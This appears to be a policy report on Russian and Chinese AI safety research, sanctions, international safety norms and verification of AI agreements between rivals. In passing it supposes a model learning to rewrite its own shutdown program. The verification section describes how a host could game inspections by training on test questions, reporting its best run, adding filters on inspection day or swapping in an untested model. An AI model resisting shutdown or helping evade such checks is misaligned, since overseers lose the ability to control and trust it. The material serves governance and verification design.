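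### Co-authors, citations, conferences and code

Studies of scientific exchange mostly count joint papers, because databases record each author's institution and country. These counts are incomplete because not every collaboration leads to a publication, as Chinchilla-Rodríguez, Bu and colleagues (2020) point out in *An empirical review of the different variants of the Probabilistic Affinity Index*.

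Citations come closer than co-authorship to measuring what people read. Sanctions restrict citing less than they restrict writing together, so citations could continue after co-authorship stops. Conference attendance measures personal contact, and it may fall years before the number of joint papers does.

A co-authorship study would miss the reuse of code, which is harder to count but matters a great deal for trusted AI. In 2022 Turdakov and colleagues reported that the Moscow centre's crash tests had found seven errors in PyTorch and one in TensorFlow. A scan of the source code found 13 in PyTorch and eight in TensorFlow. The centre told the developers about the errors and proposed fixes for some. The centre in turn built its trusted versions from PyTorch 1.11.0 and TensorFlow 2.8.2, and it has to keep checking and merging the changes that foreign developers make.

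### The affinity index

Large countries share many papers with everyone simply because they publish so much. The affinity index corrects for size. It divides the number of joint papers that two countries have by the number they would have if co-authors came together at random:

expected joint papers = (A's papers × B's papers) / all papers

affinity index = observed joint papers / expected joint papers

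Suppose a database holds 10,000 papers. Country A has an author on 3,000 of them, country B has one on 400, and both have authors on 40. Since A appears on 30 per cent of all papers, it would be expected by chance to appear on 30 per cent of B's, or 120. The index is 40/120, or 0.33, so the two countries work together a third as often as expected by chance.

Several recent studies of Russia use a variant called the relative intensity of collaboration. It divides B's share of A's papers (40 of 3,000, or 1.3 per cent) by B's share of the papers that A had no part in (360 of 7,000, or 5.1 per cent). This gives 0.26 instead of 0.33, and the same calculation from B's side gives 0.32. The result also depends on which countries the researchers include, so indexes from different studies are seldom comparable.

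Rousseau (2023) warns against assuming that a higher value of such a ratio means two countries have a greater affinity for working together. The ratio can also stay the same while cooperation falls sharply. If B's output halves and its joint papers with A fall from 40 to 20, the database now holds 9,800 papers, of which A has 2,980. The number of joint papers expected by chance is then 61, and 20/61 is still 0.33.

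### Russian science since 2022

*The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examined Russian articles in Web of Science, a database that covers mainly international journals. The number of articles fell sharply after the invasion of Ukraine, but the share with a foreign co-author hardly changed.

The same researchers gave later figures in *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?* (Times Higher Education). Scientists in Russia published 6,265 papers in January 2022 and 3,282 in January 2024, a drop of 48 per cent. Papers with a foreign co-author fell by 45 per cent, from 1,451 in April 2022 to 791 in April 2024 (the article swaps these two numbers). The international share stayed at around 40 per cent.

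Russia's mix of research partners changed after the invasion of Ukraine. Figures from Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, show that joint work declined with most of its biggest partners, including the United States and Germany. China's share of Russian papers was 7.1 per cent in 2021, 7.7 per cent in 2022 and 7.4 per cent in 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Russian research 'increasingly isolated' amid Ukraine war*.

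China became Russia's largest research partner, mainly because other partners withdrew. Science|Business' *China becomes Russia's biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties* reports 3,538 joint papers in 2022 and 3,280 in 2023, although late entries would probably add a few hundred to the 2023 figure.

The damage also varied by field. Zhang and colleagues found a steep fall in particle physics, which depends on large machines and agreements between states. Before 2022, Russia always ranked between fifth and seventh among the countries publishing with CERN, the European physics laboratory, but it fell to eighth in 2022 and 16th in 2023. The earlier trends mostly continued in pure mathematics and soil science, where individuals can keep working together by email.

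AI safety research, like mathematics, can be done with little equipment, since two people with laptops can attack an image classifier together. The closest evidence covers computer science as a whole. In *Тенденции в международном соавторстве российских ученых в 2019–2023 гг. по данным OpenAlex*, Mokhnacheva (2025) compared Russia's ten main partners among "BRICS plus" countries with nine Western countries and Japan. In computer science, the share of joint papers rose or held steady with nine of the ten BRICS-plus partners and fell with nine of the ten others.

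Mokhnacheva finds that an average of only 2.4 per cent of Russian papers over the five years had Chinese co-authors, about a third of Clarivate's figures. Most of the difference probably arises because OpenAlex, the free database Mokhnacheva used, includes many more local publications than Clarivate's, and these seldom have foreign co-authors.

European studies separate papers by two countries from papers by three or more. For two-country papers, Engels and Rousseau (2025), in *The relative intensity of bilateral and multilateral co-authorship with Russia since 1995*, found that the intensity of Russia's co-authorship fell rapidly with Germany and Ukraine and rose rapidly with China. It changed more slowly for papers by three or more countries. The European Commission suspended Russian public bodies from its research programmes in 2022. Hladchenko (2026), in *Bilateral and multilateral scientific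 collaboration of EU member states*, found that in 2024 multilateral co-authorship with Russia was still above the level expected by chance for 14 older EU members, and 2.5 times that level for 13 newer ones.

A paper from a large consortium may have hundreds of authors, so a Russian and a Polish researcher can be co-authors without ever having spoken. Papers with authors from only two countries are better evidence of direct contact. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) suggests that even this kind of collaboration was largely stable between 2021 and 2024, but the result is an average over nine countries and could hide a sharp fall in one of them.

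### How much the sanctions caused

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in Russian output mainly to domestic causes, such as repression and emigration. In 2023, for example, the science ministry dismissed the director of the Academy's institute for American and Canadian studies three days after he published an article on Russia's "imperial complexes". Zhang and colleagues also checked whether foreign journals had turned Russians away. The main publishers of Russian work had not changed, and Russian output in 30 Russian journals fell by 25 per cent between 2022 and 2023, when it should have risen if foreign editors were rejecting more papers.

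One of the four authors used to work for the Russian science ministry, but the conclusion is hardly favorable to the ministry. The finding is good evidence against a general boycott by foreign journals. It doesn't show that sanctions had little effect, because a laboratory that can't buy equipment or read foreign journals will publish less of everything. Its output falls while its international share stays the same, which is the pattern that Zhang and colleagues attribute to domestic causes.

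According to Russia's science ministry, cited in The Moscow Times (2024), researchers in all disciplines had lost access to most foreign databases, digital libraries and scientific cloud services since March 2022. Russian output in Scopus fell by almost a fifth that year, the first decrease in 16 years. AI researchers probably suffered less from the loss of access than doctors or chemists did, because most machine-learning papers are free online.

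Emigration is easier to study because researchers can follow individual authors. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) tracked 887,624 scholars in Russia and counted people as departed only if all their papers from 2014 onwards listed foreign institutions. Ding estimated the trend in departures before 2014 and tested for a jump or a change of slope in 2014 and 2022. Departures rose significantly after both dates, though Ukraine lost a far larger share of its researchers. Ding also cites an estimate that Russia loses about 0.8 per cent of its active researchers a year. Unless those who left were extraordinarily productive, a loss of that size can't explain why monthly output halved in two years.

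Emigration also distorts the co-authorship figures. When a researcher moves from Moscow to Berlin and finishes a paper with former colleagues, the paper counts as Russian–German instead of Russian. The steady share of papers with international co-authors may therefore partly reflect emigration.

| Study | Database and years | Why it can't isolate the effect of sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Web of Science, 2000–2023 | Sanctions that slow all research look like a domestic decline |
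| Mokhnacheva | OpenAlex, 2019–2023 | The trends begin before the invasion and include the pandemic |
| Ding | OpenAlex, 2000–2023 | War and sanctions began together, with only two years of data afterwards |
| Hladchenko | OpenAlex and Scopus, 2000–2024 | Large projects go on publishing for years after members leave |

Most of these data end before the US Treasury listed AIRI in August 2024 and ISP RAS that October, so they are also of limited use for studying how sanctions affected trusted AI research. A better study would compare the two institutes with unlisted Russian groups in the same field, before and after the listings. All of them faced the same war and lost the same databases, so a larger fall at the listed institutes would be much stronger evidence that sanctions caused it.

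### The United States and China

American and Chinese researchers co-wrote about four times as many AI papers in 2021 as in 2010. But the number grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021, according to Stanford figures in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The study links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries.

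Relative to the size of both countries, research ties between the United States and China had been weakening for much longer. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) compared collaboration and citation in almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 in OpenAlex with random networks in which each country kept, on average, its real number of partners and joint papers. They measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the random results vary. Since 2000, American and Chinese researchers have written together and cited each other less than chance would predict, and both gaps have widened.

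Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had unusually strong research ties with 46 countries and China had them with 17, but the two did not have such ties with each other. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Italy and Japan moved closer to both. Russia was among the countries moving towards China.

The papers end in 2021, so neither the American chip controls of October 2022 nor BAAI's listing in 2025 can have caused any of this. Political tension may have contributed from 2018, when the US Justice Department began investigating researchers with Chinese links, but it can't explain why the gap was already widening in the 2000s.

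Collaboration with foreign researchers may also have declined because Chinese universities are improving, which gives their researchers more good partners at home. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields examined between 2018 and 2022. The share fell least in engineering, by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 17.3 in psychology. If restrictions on sensitive technology had been the main cause, engineering should have had the largest drop.

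Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the intensity of US–China collaboration fell after 2016 while that of UK–China collaboration rose. China's growth and the pandemic affected both relationships, so the difference suggests that politics also mattered. The comparison covers all sciences, though, and may not hold for AI, where Gallo and colleagues found Britain drifting away from China too.

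As much knowledge can cross the border even when co-authorship falls. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China had become the largest contributor to the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top institution, as The Wire China reported. An American at the conference could learn more about Chinese research than in earlier years without writing a paper with anyone in China. The dispute over the conference's sanctions rule therefore matters more than a small change in the affinity index, because if Chinese researchers take their best work elsewhere, foreigners will lose an easy way to see it.

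### Barriers raised at home

In 2013 Russia launched a programme to put five of its universities in the world's top 100. It failed to do so, but it paid for foreign exchanges, and the participating universities published many more papers in journals covered by Web of Science. Its 2021 successor, Priority 2030, has no targets for international collaboration. It also counts only journal articles, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

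After February 2022, Russians had trouble getting visas and paying conference fees. The number of conference papers they published fell even more sharply than the number of journal articles. This hurt AI research in particular, because machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

In March 2022 the Russian government suspended its requirements for researchers to publish in journals covered by Web of Science or Scopus. The science ministry later drew up a "White List" of approved journals, which still includes many foreign titles. Russian researchers could therefore continue to publish abroad, but had less reason to. The change also complicates the statistics, because counts based on Web of Science fall when articles move to Russian journals it doesn't cover, even if researchers write just as many.

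Some groups still collaborate internationally. HSE University's *Публикации на конференциях A\* по тематике искусственного интеллекта* lists ten papers at leading conferences in 2024, all with English titles. One of them, on compressing large language models, had co-authors in the United States, Austria and Switzerland, and its code is public.

China has also restricted foreign access to its research. In April 2023 CNKI, the country's largest academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from some of its collections, including dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. Chinese work on frontier AI safety is less affected, because much of it appears in English on open websites. The restrictions matter more to analysts who want to know which institute trained a researcher or what engineers write for one another in Chinese.

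### An English report and a set of Russian slides

Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its July 2025 risk report in English and posted it on arXiv, a free archive of research papers. Anyone can download it, quote it and repeat its tests. When the laboratory published version 1.5, readers could compare the two and see that the new version no longer covered biology and chemistry.

The Russian draft standard on secure AI development is much harder to follow from abroad. Outsiders know it from the Russian-language slides of a talk, so a foreign reader has to learn that the talk took place, find the slides, translate them and work out each requirement from a few words. A slide can easily leave out whether a company "must" or "should" analyse its dataset, which could decide whether the company passes an inspection.

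The Russian draft standard may nevertheless have more influence on companies, because FSTEC could enforce it, whereas the Shanghai laboratory's yellow lines are voluntary. Yet a study based on publications would count the Shanghai report and miss the draft standard. Within China, the laboratory reports its experiments in English, while TC260 writes its standards in Chinese. In both countries, foreigners can more easily read what researchers tell their peers than what officials require of companies.

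The Moscow centre's papers are more accessible than its standards, but it is unclear how many are in English because Math-Net.Ru doesn't divide the centre's 548 publications by language. The centre's founding paper gives a partial answer for 2022, when its researchers had nine papers at top-ranked conferences and seven in journals from the top quarter of their fields. Nearly all the centre's own research cited in the founding paper is in English. These are the results the centre most wanted to show, so the proportion in English is probably lower for its other work.

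ISP RAS also lists 164 publications for 2025, all in its own *Proceedings* and all with English titles. The titles don't reliably show which language the articles are in. For example, the paper on SLAVA, the test based on Russian school exams, is written in Russian.

Math-Net.Ru lists only four citations of the founding paper, which announced a national programme. The site specialises in Russian mathematics and can miss citations elsewhere, and some readers will have cited the English version, which came out separately in *Doklady Mathematics*.

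### The wrong institute

The English abstract of the same paper, by Turdakov and colleagues, contains a mistake that could have had legal consequences. According to the Russian text, the government's AI project created the centre *na baze ISP RAN*, meaning "at ISP RAS". The English abstract places it at "the Institute for Systems Analysis". The Russian initials differ by one letter, ИСП for system programming and ИСА for systems analysis, so the translator probably confused them. AIRI's English page for the paper repeats the error.

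Two of the paper's 20 authors worked at the Institute for Systems Analysis. The institute belongs to the "Informatics and Management" centre, which the Treasury put on its SDN List in August 2024. A separate body with almost the same name, the Scientific Research Institute for System Analysis, had been on the list since 2 August 2022, according to Lursoft's *Lists of sanctions* (2022).

An American conference organiser who read the English abstract in 2023 might have searched the SDN List for "Institute for Systems Analysis" and found the 2022 entry. The organiser could then have rejected work from the Moscow centre out of caution, even though the Treasury didn't list ISP RAS until October 2024. The mistake matters less now that the listings cover all three bodies, but someone could still put the wrong name on a licence application. Lursoft's entry includes a Russian tax number, which is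 a safer identifier than a name because it doesn't change in translation.

### Machine translation

A foreign reader can now get a usable English version of a Russian or Chinese paper in seconds. There is much less evidence on how accurate these translations are for AI security papers. WMT, the best-known yearly contest for translation systems, has mostly tested them on news, speech, social media and fiction. General-purpose language models did best in most of its language pairs in 2024, but its Russian test was from English into Russian, and these readers need Russian into English.

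The founding paper's vocabulary suggests where translation mistakes are likely. Its word for a hidden trigger in a model is *zakladka*, which in everyday Russian means a bookmark, and its word for the quality that makes AI trusted is *doverennost*, which usually means a power of attorney. A good language model should translate both correctly in a full article, where the surrounding sentences make the meaning clear, but a six-word slide provides much less context. *Bezopasnost* can mean "safety" or "security", and even a human translator may be unable to choose between them, since the author may not have decided which was meant.

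Machine translation would probably have prevented the mistake about the institute, because the Russian text was correct. Readers who need to rely on a detail should therefore translate the original themselves and check names and numbers against it, even when there is an official English abstract. Translation cannot recover the requirements that the slides on the draft standard omit.

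## How these institutes take part in international safety norms

Chinese institutes take part in most of the bodies where scientists and governments work out common rules for advanced AI. Russian institutes are largely absent, except from bodies open to every country. This matters because participants choose the terms and tests other countries will use.

| Body | What it produces | Chinese participants | Russian participants |
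|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods | None at its founding | None |
| International AI Safety Report, first edition (January 2025) | A summary of the science for governments | Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences); Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin (Tsinghua) | None |
| Singapore Consensus (May 2025) | A list of research priorities | Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin (Tsinghua), among others | None listed |
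| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Joint statements by scientists | BAAI, host in 2024; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, co-host in 2025 | None listed |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | International standards | China Electronics Standardization Institute | Technical Committee 164 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Reports to UN members | Wang Jian (Chinese Academy of Engineering); Song Haitao (Shanghai Jiao Tong University) | Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank) |
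| BRICS | Declarations | The government | The government |

### Reports and dialogues between scientists

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 30 countries nominated experts to a panel that advised on the first edition. China nominated Zeng Yi, who leads Beijing-AISI. Ukraine also had a member, but Russia did not. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so a seat on the panel gives a country some influence over how the report describes the dangers without committing it to anything.

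The Singapore Consensus came from an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It divides safety research into measuring risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems after release. The organisers looked for subjects on which rivals could share results because each would gain if the other's systems were safer. The resulting agenda has no budget or deadline, and it is hard to tell whether any laboratory has changed its plans because of it.

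The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings of senior scientists, mainly from China and the West. In March 2024 the participants at a meeting hosted by BAAI in Beijing agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power
- help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious harm
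- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

In its July 2025 risk report, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for something close to four of these five, all except seeking power. The overlap doesn't prove that the scientists' statement shaped the tests, since Western laboratories had similar lists by then. But several Chinese institutions were involved in both the statement and the tests, and a Chinese laboratory could now present such tests at home as part of an agreement reached in Beijing.

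The war in Ukraine is an obvious reason for the absence of Russians. Another is that these meetings are mostly about language models and loss of control, while ISP RAS is known for its work on software security and attacks on classifiers, so an organiser might not think to invite it. Since October 2024 an American organiser would also need a licence to pay for ISP RAS researchers' travel.

### China and the network of institutes

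China was included at first, signing the declaration at Bletchley Park alongside the United States. The separation came at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, when the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on cooperation between their safety institutes. China attended only the ministers' meeting the following day.

When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, China had several candidates for the role of national institute but had not agreed on which to send. The Commerce Department housed both the American institute, which hosted the meeting, and the office restricting China's access to advanced chips. The department would have found it awkward to invite a Chinese institute to compare testing methods while deciding which Chinese institutes to put on the Entity List.

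CnAISDA removed the first obstacle three months later but could not remove the second, and it had not joined the network by the end of 2025. By then the network had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The two best-known institutes had also dropped the word. Britain's replaced "Safety" with "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China's association, which was founded partly to match the foreign safety institutes, still had "safety" in its English name.

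CnAISDA debuted in Paris in February 2025 and held a session with foreign speakers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Neither event led to a joint test or an agreement with a foreign institute. As one would expect of a loose network, its members have achieved more abroad on their own. Tsinghua professors, for example, helped plan the Singapore conference. A foreign institute with a technical proposal would probably do better to write to Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Laboratory directly.

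In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to start a regular dialogue about advanced AI, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for incidents.

The two governments did not fully agree on a name for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The White House told reporters that both leaders had accepted the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, and the Chinese one has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI". The difference is harmless here because both governments mean the same technology, but it might matter if an official later argued that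 an incident with an ordinary chatbot was not an "SI incident" and did not have to be reported.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

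The dialogue could give Chinese institutes a regular exchange with American testers, which the network did not provide. It could also leave the institutes out if only diplomats and security officials take part.

### How a test becomes a standard

Standards committees are slower and duller than summits, but they are one of the few places where Russian and Chinese experts still work on the same documents as Americans. The committee for AI is a joint subcommittee of two standards organisations, ISO and IEC. An American body runs its secretariat, and it held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. Countries vote, not institutes. A test from a laboratory therefore has to pass through a national committee, roughly as follows:

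1. Researchers publish a method and persuade their national committee to propose it.
2. The participating countries vote on whether to start work, and several of them must promise to supply experts.
3. A working group writes drafts, and the countries comment and vote on them.
4. ISO and IEC publish the result, which any country may translate and adopt as a national standard.

Robustness testing is one example, although in Russia's case the idea came from abroad. In 2013 researchers at Google and several universities described adversarial examples, and a large research literature followed. The committee turned part of it into ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a 2021 technical report on assessing the robustness of neural networks. It sorts the methods into statistical tests, formal proofs and empirical trials. Russia adopted a translation of the report in 2022 as GOST R 70462.1-2022, which uses the English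 loanword *robastnost*. This brought the main research subject of the Moscow trusted AI centre into Russia's national standards.

A state institute's terms can also spread abroad, as the Belarusian institute's definitions did through the CIS model law. This route is much easier than going through ISO because the CIS has few members and the institute had written the first draft.

China's test for chatbots began as a TC260 document and became a national standard, but it has not become an international one. If China proposed it to ISO, most other countries would reject the risks it lists concerning core socialist values. They might still accept its structure of question banks, pass marks and limits on refusals, and each country could fill the bank with its own questions. Results from different countries would then have the same form, which an engineer would call a success for international standards,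 although two chatbots could both score 95 per cent on tests that count opposite answers as correct.

ISP RAS's draft on secure AI development would raise fewer objections because its data-handling requirements are not specific to Russia. Russian experts could propose them to the committee without a summit or an invitation, though many countries would hesitate to support a text connected with an institute under American sanctions.

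### The UN and BRICS

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members the following February, over American opposition. The members serve as individuals. Neznamov is on the panel although his employer, Sberbank, has been on the SDN List since 2022. That listing would keep any paper of his out of NeurIPS.

The panel concluded in its latest report that deploying AI rapidly and on a large scale without controls carries great risks, according to Xinhua's *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (2026). The first UN dialogue on AI governance followed in Geneva in early July 2026, where the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global mechanism. Delegates supported flexible rules, more technical cooperation and a smaller digital divide. Few governments would oppose these aims, but they are so general that it would be hard to test whether a model violates them.

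BRICS, which includes Russia, China, India, Brazil and Iran, issued a leaders' statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. In it, the leaders call for the UN to have a central role and give considerable attention to development and national sovereignty. Governments write such statements, and a technical institute has little to contribute to them unless they lead to a common test. China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which started in Shanghai in 2026.

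Russia therefore takes part mainly in intergovernmental forums, and much less in the meetings where researchers debate what counts as a dangerous capability and how to measure one.

### Three statements in November 2026

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published Qing Yuan's essay on AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI would improve itself ever faster, models might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website published the warning again on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

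Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before the warning, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described in September. The internet regulator's standards committee had also made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The essay is stronger than either because it mentions survival.

Vladimir Putin spoke on 26 November at AI Journey, Sberbank's yearly conference in Moscow. The news agency RIA Novosti reported in one line that Russia must itself "control" the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models (*Путин: РФ должна сама контролировать безопасность отечественных ИИ-моделей*, 2026). *Путин: Россия должна сама контролировать безопасность отечественных ИИ-моделей* (RT, 2026) quotes him in slightly different words, saying that Russians must themselves "determine the requirements" for these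 things. The verb in the headlines, *kontrolirovat*, often means to check or inspect, so the two versions are closer in Russian than in English, and neither refers to keeping control of an AI system that resists.

The rest of the speech supports this reading. According to Badich (2026), in *Путин поручил защитить россиян от угроз ИИ*, Putin wanted to protect the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and business without excessive bans, and to stop anyone abroad from shutting everything down at the press of a button. He also asked public bodies to digitise more material for training Russian models, which he called a matter of the sovereignty of "our thinking" (Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях*, 2026).

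Four days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors.

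The day before, the director and research director of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. Nobody therefore yet knows how to comply with some of the rules requested in the proposal.

| | Qing Yuan in *Qiushi* | Putin | British government |
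|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Models that escape human constraints; misuse; mistakes by military AI | Dependence on foreign suppliers; foreign values; threats to infrastructure | AI that improves itself without human control; misuse |
| Who controls what | People control AI | Russia sets requirements for Russian models | People control AI |
| Who makes the rules | Each state chooses its own system, and multilateral bodies coordinate | Russia | G20 members agree on common guardrails |
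| Next step | Cooperation on subjects such as disaster relief | A new national AI strategy to 2036 | Draft standards from the AI Security Institute before the G20 meets in Miami |

The date of the Russian strategy in the row on the next step comes from Izvestia's *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта»* (2026).

### Agreement in substance and agreement in words

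All three accept that governments, not companies, should set requirements for advanced models. Beyond that, Beijing and London agree most closely. Both describe AI that improves itself faster than people can follow and conclude that humans must stay in control of it.

They also share a more practical concern about how AI flaws and incidents are reported. Qing Yuan complains that countries have different rules on when to report a flaw in an AI model, and that in 2026 a single defect in a widely used open model harmed companies in dozens of countries without information reaching them. Britain wants developers to report incidents quickly, and a bill before its parliament would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. A common form and deadline for reporting flaws would satisfy both. Officials could write one in weeks, and neither country would lose its lead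 by adopting it.

Putin uses similar words to express different concerns. Suppose a Russian company trains a model in a Russian data centre, and the model learns to rewrite the program that would shut it down. No foreigner can switch it off and it answers questions about history as the examiners wish, so it meets the concerns in Putin's speech, but it violates the principle that Britain and Qing Yuan share. An American model that obeys its operators perfectly would follow that principle but would not meet Putin's concerns if its owner could cut off Russian users.

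His sentence could be read more broadly, since "behaviour" could include resisting shutdown. The next day, Russia's digital ministry published its draft rules for sovereign and national models, but the values check in those rules, as reported, includes no test for loss of control.

The word "independent" can also mislead. Britain uses it for experts who don't depend on the developer. The Russian ministry uses it in the same sense for ISP RAS, although the institute is not independent of the government. Qing Yuan regrets that rivalry has blocked joint risk assessments but insists that each sovereign state may choose its own way of governing AI. If a British official asked to send outside experts into a Chinese laboratory, the reply might include both points.

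China's position on who should write the rules is therefore closer to Russia's. Qing Yuan attacks countries that bypass the UN to form "clubs", impose one set of values and use export controls to split the industry. That description fits the original network of safety institutes fairly well, but it fits the Manchester Compact less well because China and Russia both belong to the G20. But the G20 decides by consensus, so either country could hold up the text or weaken it until it permits everything they already do.

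A weakness of the *Qiushi* essay is that it would begin cooperation with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which is a slow start if advanced AI might threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argues that the great powers trust each other too little to begin anywhere harder. That may be true, but two months earlier Beijing had agreed to an incident channel with Washington, which is closer to the danger the essay describes.

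### Whether Russia has to take part

A rule about training the most capable models needs the support of the governments whose companies train them, at present mainly the United States and China. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that put 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital in a few developed countries. The essay uses these figures to argue for including more countries, but they also mean that a rule could cover most models if only a few governments agreed to it.

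Smaller groups also seem to get more done. Trump and Xi produced a dialogue and an incident channel in September. On 19 November they met again in Shenzhen, this time with Putin, who said afterwards that the three had talked about AI and broadly agreed on the need to prevent threats to security (RT's *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ*, 2026). The joint declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons, but does not mention AI. One meeting about many subjects is weak evidence, and this one achieved little on any of them, according to CBS News' *Trump, Xi and Putin sit down for a rare 3-way meeting* (2026). Still, it does not support the idea that adding a third country would speed up progress.

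However, an agreement between only two countries may not last. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to hinder cooperation. If either government loses interest in the dialogue, no third party has a role in continuing it.

The better argument for including Russia is that dangerous capabilities spread. If Russian developers are six to eight months behind, according to a reported summary of the digital minister's remarks, a capability that appears in an American laboratory in January could reach Moscow between July and September. An agreement that binds only the leading countries would delay the spread of such capabilities to Russia by months. The delay could be longer if the agreement covered the release of open weights, because Russian companies can start from foreign models. Washington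 and Beijing could thus slow Russian progress without Russia's signature, but Russian officials would take this as proof that they were right to want sovereign models.

Russia's absence is a more serious gap for rules about how AI is used, because attacking a power grid or a water system with AI doesn't require the best model. Russia has such large cyber forces that a ban on these attacks would reassure few of its neighbours if it weren't included, and an incident channel without Russia could miss the cases where a warning was most urgent. Its absence is also a more serious gap for rules on military AI, where Qing Yuan fears that a mistaken algorithm could escalate a conflict.

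It makes sense for the United States and China to start on rules for training and releasing frontier models, and for Russia to join them on misuse, military systems and the reporting of flaws. Reporting flaws suits ISP RAS, which has spent years finding errors in widely used software. Britain plans to publish draft standards before the Miami meeting and could begin by asking the institute for written comments on them. As of February 2026 ISP RAS was not on Britain's sanctions list, and commenting on a public document requires no money, equipment or travel. The request would also show whether the institute's researchers have anything to say about loss of control when a foreign government asks them directly.

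## Joint testing and verification between rivals

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company may release a frontier model until somebody has tested whether it helps with cyberattacks. Each government would want to know whether the other's companies were obeying. Verification means checking, by methods both sides accept, that a party does what it agreed to do. Here an inspector would have to check the test result and whether the released model is the one that was tested. If the rule covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, the inspector would also have to check how much was used to train each model.

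*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into four tasks. For computing that a state declares, inspectors confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models have the required properties. The other two tasks are to look for undeclared computing in known data centres and in hidden ones. Each task needs different evidence, and a state could pass one check while cheating on another.

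### Checking a test result

The host, the state whose model is under inspection, hands over a score, the model's answers and the test settings. From these the inspector learns how capable the model is, and may learn more than the host intended. For example, prompting methods that bring out a model's best performance could help a rival improve its own models. The inspector can also reveal secrets to the host through its test questions, since a thorough set of questions about making a pathogen would interest a weapons programme.

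A host that knows the test questions in advance can train the model on them. The host can also run the test ten times and report the best result, or switch on an extra filter for the day of the inspection. An inspector who wants to embarrass the host can report only the questions on which the model did badly.

An inspector can use a hash to show the host that it didn't pick the test questions after seeing the model's answers. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character in the file. The inspector gives the host a hash of the question file before the test and reveals the file afterwards. The host then recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. But the host can train its next model on the revealed questions, so the inspector has to write new ones for each test.

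Open weights make it much easier to test a rival's models. Many of the best Chinese models are open, so American testers can check a good deal about them without any agreement. Chinese testers usually depend on online services, and American companies can cut off their access.

### Checking which model people use

A company could test a cautious model and release a different one. To rule this out, the host provides a hash of the tested model's weights and a record of requests that the released system has answered. The inspector picks some of these requests at random, runs them again on the tested weights and compares the answers. If these checks run on a small computer cluster that both sides guard, the inspector needs to learn only whether the answers match.

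Random checks catch frequent cheating quickly. If a company uses a different model for 1 per cent of requests, a check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

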